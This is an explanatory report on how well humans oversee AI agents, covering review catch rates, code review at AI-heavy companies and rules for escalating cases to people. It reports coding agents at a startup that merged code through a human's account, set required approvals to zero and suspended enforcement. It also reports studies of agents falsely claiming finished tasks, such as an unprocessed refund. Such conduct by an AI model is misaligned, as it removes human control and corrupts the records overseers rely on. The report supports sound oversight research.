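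A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits with people's tendency to be less watchful when a machine is reliable.

### Why the results differ so much

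| Experiment | What people reviewed | How much of it was wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission prompts for commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | Silent errors in a third of tasks, visible failures in another third | 39% of silent errors |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers to research questions | Half | 54% |
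| Yan, people asked about every action | Descriptions of everyday actions | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

The catch rate was lowest in the experiment where mistakes were rarest. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in visual search, the task of finding a target among other items, such as a weapon in a luggage scan. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

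*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People demanded more evidence before they reported a target, but they did not reliably become worse at telling targets from other items.

In a simplified version of the invoice example, suppose the clerk judges how suspicious each invoice looks. Correct invoices score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A clerk who rejects everything above 1 catches 84% of the wrong invoices but also rejects 16% of the correct ones. With 1,000 invoices a day and 20 errors, the clerk catches about 17 errors and raises 155 false alarms. If the clerk raises the threshold to 2, false alarms drop to about 22, but the clerk catches only 10 errors.

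The clerk judges invoices equally well in both cases. The higher threshold lets through about seven more errors, which cost the company around $2,700 a day, though it feels sensible because it avoids many false alarms. The lower threshold is better for the company unless each false alarm costs more than about $20.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets. They concluded instead that people miss rare targets mainly when their minds wander. This explanation calls for a different remedy, since telling a clerk to be stricter will not help if the clerk's mind has wandered.

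The visual-search results may overstate the problem in approval work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and approvers rarely get that feedback. Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, possibly because journals favour striking results. However, professionals such as radiologists and security officers were not reliably less affected than novices.

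Rarity cannot explain every mistaken approval, because people also approve problems they have noticed. In Yan's study, actions beyond the request made up 39% of the prompts for people who decided on every action and 70% for those who saw only escalated ones. If rarity were the main problem, the second group should have blocked more, but it did not. When the assistant asked to buy a lounge pass, people could easily see what it wanted to do and had to decide whether it should.

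#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead people to follow bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives some of the clearest figures on how often people catch mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

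The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Many approval screens also make rejecting more work than approving, because a useful rejection needs an explanation and an approval takes one click.

Other studies find less automation bias, or find that people lean towards rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the American public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public (3.9% against 9.0%), and both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies and found that many results showing automation bias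 came from paid online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing work like their own found weaker evidence of the bias, or none. Developers might therefore catch more mistakes on their own projects than Anthropic's testers did, although the mammogram study shows that experts doing familiar work can still be misled.

#### Information, skill and stakes

Reviewers also need to know what an action will do. Yan's participants saw the action's consequence in plain words, but a developer may see only a line of code. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers approved far fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed context that a basic prompt left out.

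Skill in the work matters more than familiarity with agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. Participants also fixed far fewer errors in the hardest task (8%) than in the easiest (75%).

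People also check less when they think little is at stake. One participant in the same study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve much effort. Low stakes are a weakness of nearly all these experiments, because nobody loses money or data in a simulation. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but real work also brings deadlines and far more prompts.

### Choosing and improving a catch rate

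Whether review saves the invoice company money depends on the catch rate. If the clerk catches 13.6% of the errors, each $2 review saves an average of $1.09, less than it costs. At 60%, it saves $4.80. The clerk has three minutes and the original documents, so the task is closer to checking finished work than to answering a permission prompt. But only 2% of the invoices are wrong, a much smaller share than in the experiments with higher catch rates. The company would do better to measure its own rate by planting known errors among the invoices and counting how many the clerks catch.

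Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, improved detection in the ordinary trials. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. By the same logic, planted duplicate invoices might help a clerk find duplicates but not altered bank details.

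Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed in earlier research, including making people wait before they could answer and showing them the areas they had not yet looked at. An approval button that stays inactive for five seconds may therefore do little. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, but none of the agent experiments above tested this.

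Telling people which errors they missed may help them catch more. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the gain. But when errors are rare, feedback on every case mostly confirms that nothing was wrong, which can make people expect even fewer errors. Feedback that draws attention to missed errors avoids this problem.

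Planted cases are not always the best use of a reviewer's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that planted cases did not improve detection over having a second person read the same images.

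## Review and approve under volume: code review in companies

A pull request is a proposal by a developer or a coding agent to change a program's shared code. In a review, someone other than the author reads the changes and comments, asks for corrections or approves them. After approval, someone can merge the changes into the shared code.

Code review applies review-and-approve to finished work, and it leaves unusually good records. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, logs who opened each pull request, which account approved it and when it merged. Unlike the participants in the experiments on catch rates, the reviewers in these logs were doing their own jobs, with real deadlines and consequences. The logs show how people reviewed, but not how many mistakes they missed, because nobody planted errors in their work.

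### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

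The estimate of AI's effect on output compares each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Actual output per active developer rose more, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but part of that increase occurred for everyone at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of that part came from AI.

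The review figures have no such comparison group because reviewing changed across the whole company at once, so they show only trends, though large ones.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

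Over the same period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code because the company now handled about 310 pull requests for every 100 it used to handle. On that scale, the number without any human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were examining more changes than before. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but there is no way to identify them from the logs.

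In 2025, the time from first saved work to merge rose until the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours. That figure fell in early 2026, but only because the company kept up with the volume by sending work around its reviewers, so fewer changes went through careful review. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 114 hours at the peak and still more than 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose sharply.

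### What a stable merge rate can hide

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. These figures are not enough to conclude that quality held up.

The merge rate cannot support that conclusion, because it depends on reviewers' decisions and the reviewing itself had changed. In a hypothetical case, if 10% of changes are defective and reviewers catch 80% of those, they reject 8 out of 100 changes and merge 92, of which 2 are defective. If the defect rate doubles to 20% and the catch rate falls to 40%, they still reject 8 and merge 92, but 12 of the merged changes are defective. The merge rate can therefore stay the same even when the submitted changes get worse and reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects.

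Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, but they still depend on someone noticing the problem and choosing to undo the change instead of patching it. Their share of pull requests can also fall while developers undo more work. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code, but in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that slower problems, such as code that is harder to maintain, remain possible.

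### Who approved the change?

The company's figures for human review include any approval from an account that looks like a person's. Counting approvals that way would have been a mistake at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. Manji, its technical lead, studied its records in *Who Approved This?* (2026). Bashi AI's software reads confidential financial documents, and the startup was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data, so it had to show who had approved every change.

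From 3 October 2026, GitHub let a change into the main version only if an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed. All 263 changes merged by 16 October, excluding routine bot updates, met both conditions. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also showed signs that an agent had helped write it, but GitHub showed one person as the author and another as the approver.

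Manji made some of the decisions in those 71 cases and told the agent to pass them on, but left others to the agent and kept no record of which were which. The other 192 changes were approved from an engineer's account, but one of the two engineers also used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review. That engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve.

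The agents could also switch off the approval step, because they worked through Manji's login. On 29 September, when the rule still allowed exceptions, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, agents used a recorded emergency procedure to suspend enforcement and merge more changes. With enforcement suspended, a faulty script wrongly recorded four changes as having passed their tests.

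Even a careful reviewer's conditions could get lost. The engineer who used review agents approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes merged without the fix.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from listed people, and letting only people change the rules. Bashi AI is a very small company, and perhaps few others delegate approvals so freely. But any company whose agents share its employees' logins could have the same gap, and its approval records would look normal.

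### Public projects, and what counts as a review

Studies of public code seem at first to contradict the company study. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that people were increasingly reviewing agents' work. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent-written pull requests in its sample of public projects had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%.

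Both trends can be real, because the two studies counted different things. He and colleagues counted all pull requests at a company where agents went from writing almost none of the code to writing most of it, and where automated reviewers took over much of the checking. Agarwal and colleagues counted only agent-written changes, starting from a time when people often merged them unchecked.

Russo (2026) reports in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that 57.7% of merged agent-written pull requests were merged within six minutes. The data cover 33,596 pull requests to fairly popular public projects between December 2024 and July 2025, so they describe early habits rather than current practice. Pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Six minutes is little time to read code, but three of the five agents in the data open pull requests through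 the account of the developer who started them. That developer may have read the code beforehand, which GitHub would not record.

Agarwal and colleagues report that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while the corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. A company that requires review by a second person should count the developer as the author.

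| Source | What counts as a review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Any review from a person's account, with or without a comment | Share of all changes reviewed fell from 89% to 68% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Any human review of a merged agent-written change | Share without one fell from over 50% to about 14% |
| Russo | A review or comment from any account, including bots | 80% of merged agent-written changes without one went in within six minutes |
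| Manji | A valid approval from an account other than the author's | All 263 changes had one; for 71, an agent had submitted the only one |

None of these definitions measures how carefully anyone read the code, so more changes can count as reviewed even as each review becomes less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their own trend with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which the same reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

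### Is review now the bottleneck?

Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyse 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review. They found many developers complaining that agents multiply the amount of code, while reviewing capacity grows only as fast as a company can hire. These are opinions, and some come from firms that sell review tools.

The company that doubled its output offers a partial test of whether review limits output. If it did, changes should have waited longer and output should have levelled off. Changes that got a careful review did wait longer, because work arrived faster than reviewers could clear it. But output still doubled, because the company merged more changes without human review. The shortage of reviewers therefore did little to limit how much code the company merged, though it did limit how much of it people examined.

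As another sign of the bottleneck, He and colleagues report that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both kinds of change compete for the same reviewers. The delay may instead come from the AI-written changes themselves, which drew about 9% more human comments but didn't need more rounds of revision.

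At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after approval became compulsory, while weekly merges nearly tripled. But the team had also begun merging changes one at a time and had worked through a large backlog, so Manji does not attribute the longer wait to review.

Waiting times also depend heavily on the project. In Russo's analysis, differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent-written pull requests stayed open, even after allowing for the agent, the size of the change and other visible factors. An average across public projects is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular company is short of reviewers.

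### Remedies

#### Smaller changes

Reviewers have long preferred small pull requests, but agents have pushed toward larger ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) found that larger changes merged more slowly in a large sample of public projects. They estimate that a change with twice as many added lines is about 7% less likely to merge at any given moment. They did not test a size limit, and small changes may merge faster simply because they involve easier work.

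Splitting a job also creates more approvals, and the pieces still have to fit together. On 14 October, an agent at Bashi AI merged seven small pull requests into one another in 58 seconds. An engineer had approved each of them, but in six cases the approval no longer matched the version that merged. The combined change was 1,325 lines long, and GitHub required the engineer to approve it again before it could enter the main branch. Nobody can tell from the records whether the engineer read it as closely as the smaller pull requests.

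#### Automated first review

An automated reviewer can comment on a pull request within minutes, before a person looks at it. Xu and colleagues studied one such tool, GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, by comparing 689 project maintainers who began using it with others who had not yet done so. Maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests after adopting the tool, partly because people and bots submitted more. The increase in human submissions soon faded, but bot submissions kept rising.

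Human changes merged slightly faster when the tool had reviewed them, and bot changes merged more slowly. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because most of the bots followed fixed rules, for example to update outside software that a project relies on.

Automated review seems to work less well when no person takes part. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. When only automated reviewers had commented, 45.2% were merged, compared with 68.4% when only people had. Of the 98 pull requests that had only automated comments and were closed without merging, 60% had mostly noise in their comments, judged by whether the comments mentioned serious problems such as crashes or security flaws. The noise may have put developers off, but they may also have ignored these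 changes because nobody wanted them.

None of these studies measured the automated reviewers' catch rate, which matters most if they are to replace people. Replacing people is now easy because, as Manji notes, GitHub lets Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires. If a project requires only one approval and accepts Copilot's, a change can merge without a person's decision, so the project no longer uses review-and-approve.

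#### Senior sign-off

The best-known example of a sign-off rule is a disputed one at Amazon. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, describing plans for senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied requiring this and said that only one of the incidents was related to AI and none involved AI-written code. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon traced that incident to an engineer who had acted on inaccurate advice. If so, a rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied.

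The evidence for a broader measure is firmer. Fortune (2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the reset covers about 335 systems, including ordering and payments. These reports date from the start of the 90 days, so they cannot show whether the reset reduced outages.

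Requiring senior engineers to sign off all AI-assisted work would take a great deal of their time. The company that doubled its output had about 163 engineers below senior level and 181 at senior level or above, not counting managers. If the junior group produced the company average of 44 pull requests a month, nearly all of them AI-written, each senior engineer would have to sign off about 40 a month, whereas the typical reviewer there commented on about three.

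In accounts that Agarwal and colleagues collected, developers say that requiring human sign-off for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for risky changes lets the rest through quickly. Nobody in these studies tested this. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can merge without a person's review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

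## Exception handling: deciding which cases go to a person

Exception handling saves reviewers' time by leaving most cases to the agent, so it depends on the system escalating the right ones. An error can get through if the system doesn't send the case to a person, or if the person misses it. Flag recall is the share of all the agent's errors that the system sends to a person, and the catch rate is the share of those that the person catches. Multiplying the two gives the share of errors the company stops.

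Suppose the invoice agent escalates 100 of its 1,000 daily invoices, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so flag recall is 60%. If the clerk catches 90% of the errors they review, the company stops about 11 errors a day, or 54%. Eight of the nine errors that get through are on invoices nobody looked at. A perfect clerk would stop only one more, while raising flag recall to 80% would stop three or four more.

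A catch rate of 90% is higher than any in the experiments described earlier. But about one in eight escalated invoices is wrong, compared with one in fifty overall, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Invoice example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The amount is above $5,000, or the supplier has new bank details | Errors on invoices that no rule covers |
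| The agent's request for help | The agent cannot find the order number | Mistakes the agent does not notice |
| Confidence score | The agent puts the chance that it read the amount correctly at 70% | Confident mistakes |
| A second model's verdict | Another model reads a different amount | Mistakes that both models make |
| Random sample | One in 20 of the remaining invoices | About 19 in 20 of the errors on those invoices |

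Companies can combine several conditions for escalation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which the agent escalates a case if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. The last two conditions limit the damage an error can do, even if the agent's judgement is poor, but they are not designed to find errors. A duplicate invoice for $380 from a familiar supplier could fall within the spending limit, and a rule broad enough to catch it might flag most of the day's work.

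An agent's own request for help works best when information is missing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search old records, ask a person, or continue with parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests the information is not there. Suppose the records have an 80% chance of containing a delivery date, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success, but after two failures, a third has only a 25% chance. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask. If it has other work to do while it waits for an answer, it may be better off asking early.

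Agents also need permission to leave a question unanswered. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned wrong data without an error message. Even when software attached a warning to the suspect result, the agents reported it anyway in 64.4% of runs. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

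A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict whether coding agents would solve 100 difficult software problems. Before the agents started work, the three models agreed on 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A company that relied on a unanimous vote would have been falsely reassured.

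### Silent errors

Most triggers depend on a visible sign that a case is unusual. A silent error gives no such sign, so a person sees the case only if a fixed rule or a random sample selects it. This is the main weakness of exception handling, and better reviewers cannot fix it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim to have finished a job they have not done. The data cover 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. In one, an agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no refund. Agents made such false claims in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two areas. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3% of failures. Independent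 checking may explain the difference, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

Advani then tested two ways of finding the false claims. One used a language model to judge from the record whether the agent had succeeded. The other used a simple classifier trained on word patterns in earlier conversations. When each could flag 10% of conversations, the best language model found 13% of the false claims, hardly better than random, and the classifier found 72%.

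That comparison exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The published precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases but about 45% of the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge could have flagged only about 22% of the false claims within its quota. A fairer measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a random false claim as more suspicious than a random success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The classifier was still clearly better, scoring about 0.83 against 0.64 for the best judge.

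The judges seem to have taken confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done. These judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better. Half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and used it on retail ones, or vice versa.

A more direct remedy is to check the result instead of the agent's account of it. After the invoice agent reports a payment, ordinary software can look for the payment in the bank's records, compare the amount and account with the purchase order, and flag any mismatch as an exception. This catches only the mistakes that someone thought to check for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated software tests and 827 governance checks. People looking at its output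 still found about 70% of the silent failures that came to light.

Random sampling finds few errors, but it shows how many the other triggers miss. If the clerk checks 45 of the 900 unflagged invoices each day, he or she will have checked 900 after 20 working days. Eight errors among them would suggest that the triggers miss about eight a day. As Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, without a sample the company learns only about the cases it escalates. When the agent seems reliable on some type of invoice, the company then reviews fewer of those invoices and is less likely to find out if that impression is wrong.

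### How likely must an error be?

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classification system should decline to decide. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule in general form, which is to reject a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least the penalty for rejecting it.

Chow's rule needs one adjustment here, because a reviewer can miss errors. If the agent pays an invoice alone, the expected loss is the chance of an error times the loss it would cause. A review removes only the share of that loss that the clerk catches, so escalating is cheaper when

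chance of error × catch rate × loss > cost of review.

This is the earlier test of whether a review is worth its cost, applied to one invoice at a time. If an error loses the company $400, a review costs $2 and reviewers catch 90% of errors, the threshold is 2 ÷ (0.9 × 400), or about 0.56%, so the company should escalate any invoice with more than about a 1 in 180 chance of being wrong.

The threshold falls as the cost of an error rises. It would be 0.056% for a $4,000 error, so a rule based on the amount makes sense. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection also varies by case. For example, a disputed delivery that takes the clerk half an hour costs $20 to review, which raises the threshold to 5.6%.

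A threshold of 0.56% is strict, because the average invoice has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the company knew nothing else about its invoices, the rule would send all of them to the clerk. To skip the clerk's review of an invoice, the company needs good evidence that the invoice is at least three or four times less likely than average to be wrong.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a case is on, not the exact chance of error. But poor estimates can put cases on the wrong side, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed badly when the estimates had large errors. If an invoice has a 3% chance of being wrong but the system estimates 0.3%, the company skips a $2 review that would have saved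 it $10.80 on average.

### Can the agent's confidence be trusted?

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Among invoices scored at 90%, for example, the agent should be right on nine in ten. To be useful for choosing which cases go to a person, the scores must also rank wrong cases below right ones, and AUROC measures how well they do this. An agent that is right 98% of the time and scores every invoice at 98% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to escalate one invoice instead of another.

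Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show that a model's confidence can be close to its accuracy on average and still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested a small language model on questions that were nearly all about a given passage of text, and it answered 81% correctly. When the model rated its own answers, its confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 7 percentage points on average. But its AUROC was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and no confidence threshold selected a group of answers that was even 90% accurate.

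Alves and Vermeersch also trained a small classifier on the model's internal state. Its scores were worse calibrated, with an average gap of 22 points, but its AUROC was 0.88. A simple rescaling cut the gap to 0.6 points. Rescaling can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it leaves the cases in the same order, so it cannot improve a poor ranking.

With the classifier, 62% of answers could skip review at 95% accuracy. On six sets of questions the classifier had not trained on, that share fell to 21%, even with the best possible new threshold. A company that changes its suppliers, its documents or the agent's model should therefore retest its threshold.

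#### What recent models report about themselves

Recent language models are often badly overconfident on hard tasks. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave finished code an average chance of success between 61% and 77%, but only 22% to 35% of it worked. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a model 87 open mathematical problems. Its average estimated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only 10%. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking problems by how likely the model was to solve them (AUROC 0.71).

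Overconfidence also varies by model. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks, and every model overestimated its success. On one of the two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 points.

The gaps can be smaller for routine work. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found typical gaps of only about 7 points when three recent Claude models labelled texts. Processing invoices is probably closer to labelling texts than to solving open mathematical problems, but a 7-point gap is still large compared with a threshold of 0.56%.

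*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) shows that overconfidence reduces the share of errors flagged for human review. In the study, models checked AI-written text for unsupported statements. GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its decisions a confidence of at least 0.9, and these decisions included 69% of its errors. A person reviewing everything below 0.9 would see 12% of the decisions and only 31% of the errors.

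#### Better scores for invoices

Two studies of business documents found better signals than the model's own opinion. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested asking models how confident they were and asking the same question five times to see whether the answers agreed. Neither method worked well, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. Repetition did not help because a model often misreads a value the same way every time.

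Jin and colleagues then combined other evidence: whether the text was legible, whether the value was in its usual place on that kind of form, whether it passed simple checks, and whether a second model read the same value. The AUROC rose to between 0.91 and nearly 1. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, got a similar improvement on invoices with the older model GPT-4o. Part of the method was to read each document twice, first by asking for each value and then by asking what values the document contained. The first reading tends to produce values that aren't in the document and the second tends to miss inconspicuous ones, so a disagreement between them can reveal either error.

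These results do not show that a company could reach a threshold of 0.56%. With the improved score, Jin and colleagues could approve 49% to 72% of values automatically while keeping errors to 10% or less. But their models had read only 52% to 64% of the values correctly, whereas the invoice agent gets 98% of whole invoices right before anyone checks. Scores for single values can also mislead, because one wrong value makes the payment wrong. If an invoice has five values and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, all five will be right only 95% of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore scores the document's critical facts as a set.

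A low threshold is also slow to test. The company would have to check about 540 invoices with similar scores, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that their error rate was below 0.56%.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule, as used above, assumes the clerk is equally good at every kind of invoice. In learning to defer, the system instead learns where a person does better than the machine. Saketos and colleagues trace the idea to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), whose methods train a model together with a rule for handing cases to a person.

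Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the usual training objective. In simplified form, the loss on each case is

g × (machine wrong) + (1 − g) × (person wrong).

Each bracket is 1 if that decision would be wrong and 0 if right, and g is the probability that the rule leaves the case to the machine. Training adjusts both the machine and the rule to minimize the average loss.

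Suppose the invoice agent gets 10% of faded scans wrong, and a clerk reading the same scans gets 9% wrong. The agent gets 5% of part-deliveries wrong, while a clerk who can phone the warehouse gets only 1% wrong. A rule based only on the agent's chance of error would escalate the scans first. Learning to defer would escalate the part-deliveries first, because review prevents four errors per hundred part-deliveries but only one per hundred scans.

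To learn this, the company needs past cases for which it knows the agent's decision, the clerk's decision and the right answer. People sometimes disagree about the right answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* used a language model to play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer judged 45 of 125 agent actions safe, while the pragmatic one judged 87 safe.

#### Limited and tiring reviewers

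The early methods ignored limits on the reviewer's time. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that if a person can take only a tenth of the cases, they should get the tenth where their advantage over the machine is largest, even if they are better at everything. This is equivalent to escalating only the cases where the person's advantage exceeds a threshold, called the shadow price of the reviewer's time.

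Reviewers may also become less accurate during the day. Zhang and colleagues simulated people whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls with each further case. On image-classification tasks, a rule that tracked how many cases a person had already handled outperformed rules that assumed constant accuracy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy escalated 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Both studies assumed how people tire instead of measuring it, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real reviewers.

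### The queue

Even a reviewer who never tires can fall behind. Suppose one clerk handles 20 cases an hour and the agent processes its 1,000 invoices evenly over eight hours, or 125 an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from flag to decision is

1 ÷ (cases the clerk can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour).

| Share of invoices flagged | Cases arriving per hour | Average time from flag to decision |
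|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | 8 minutes |
| 15% | 18.75 | 48 minutes |
| 16% | 20 | No limit: the backlog keeps growing |

Flagging 15% of invoices instead of 10% increases the number of cases by half but makes the average time six times as long. At 15%, the clerk has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. At 16%, cases arrive on average as fast as the clerk can handle them, so the clerk never makes up time lost waiting for a case. At 20%, the agent would flag 200 invoices a day and the clerk could review at most 160, leaving at least 40 for the next morning.

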